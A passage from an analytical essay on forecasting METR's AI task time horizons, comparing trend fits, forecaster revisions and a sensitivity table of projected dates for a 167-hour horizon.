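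Changing the definition of a horizon can have an even larger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining it as the length of the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It suggests human-level horizons in about 2026–2027. The difference is several times larger than any ErnestScribbler found by varying the human times.

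Comparing models with people directly is sensible, but the point where their success curves cross is hard to measure. When the curves have nearly the same slope, a small change in either can move the crossing point by a large factor. If the model's curve is above the human one at every task length, the curves never cross. The measure would therefore rise sharply as models approached human reliability, even if their underlying progress were steady.

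### What happened after March 2025

The horizon grew faster than the full series implied. METR's update reported a horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, for November 20, 2026. The line through all eleven models gives 5.1 hours for that date, about an eighth of the reported figure, and doesn't reach 40 hours until August 2028. The line through the six models from 2024 and 2025 gives about 30 hours, less than half a doubling below the reported figure. Plotting the newest model at its release date instead of the date of the update would put both lines somewhat further below it.

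An error in the old data could not have caused a miss of this size. Removing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would not have helped, since the line through the other eight models has almost the same slope. The forecast progress was too slow because the forecast gave 2023 the same weight as 2024. Errors in the new data could explain part of the miss, since most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Those estimates would have to be eight times too long to explain all of it.

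The evidence is weaker on whether growth is still accelerating. The exponential curve in the Bayesian reanalysis, which was fitted to more recent models, implies a horizon of about 21 hours in November 2026. The reported 40 hours is less than twice that, so the difference would disappear if the lengths of the week-long tasks were overestimated by a factor of two.

Forecasts made after March 2025 missed in both directions. *AI Doubling Rate* started from five hours in November 2025, kept the seven-month doubling time and predicted a 40-hour horizon for August 2027, nine months too late. In January 2026, Cotra put the 80th percentile for the end of the year at about 40 hours, and METR reported a horizon of that length six weeks before the year ended. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. That revision may have been too high, because at 110 days per doubling,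 40 hours in late November becomes only about 52 by the end of December. The new task set makes this comparison inexact.

New evidence can move a forecast as much as a serious data error. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was a redacted assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Progress that would have taken two years at the historical rate would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that rate and 8 months at 3 times.

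The final table lists the forecast dates for a 167-hour horizon. All rows except the last two use the eleven models in METR's first series.

| Change | Doubling time | Date | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 214 days | October 2029 | None |
| All true horizons half as long | 214 days | May 2030 | 7 months later |
| All true horizons a tenth as long | 214 days | October 2031 | 23 months later |
| GPT-2's horizon twice as long | 228 days | March 2030 | 4 months later |
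| GPT-2's horizon ten times as long | 269 days | April 2031 | 17 months later |
| GPT-2's horizon a tenth as long | 177 days | November 2028 | 11 months earlier |
| Three oldest horizons twice as long | 244 days | July 2030 | 9 months later |
| Three oldest horizons half as long | 190 days | April 2029 | 7 months earlier |
| Three oldest models left out | 217 days | November 2029 | Less than a month later |
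| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 half as capable as their stand-ins | 202 days | July 2029 | 3 months earlier |
| Stand-ins dated a year later | 202 days | August 2029 | 2 months earlier |
| Five longest horizons half as long | 239 days | November 2030 | 13 months later |
| Only models from 2024 and 2025 | 127 days | October 2027 | 25 months earlier |
| Start from 40 hours in November 2026 | 110 days | July 2027 | 28 months earlier |
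| The same, with the week-long tasks half as long | 133 days | Around the start of 2028 | 22 months earlier |
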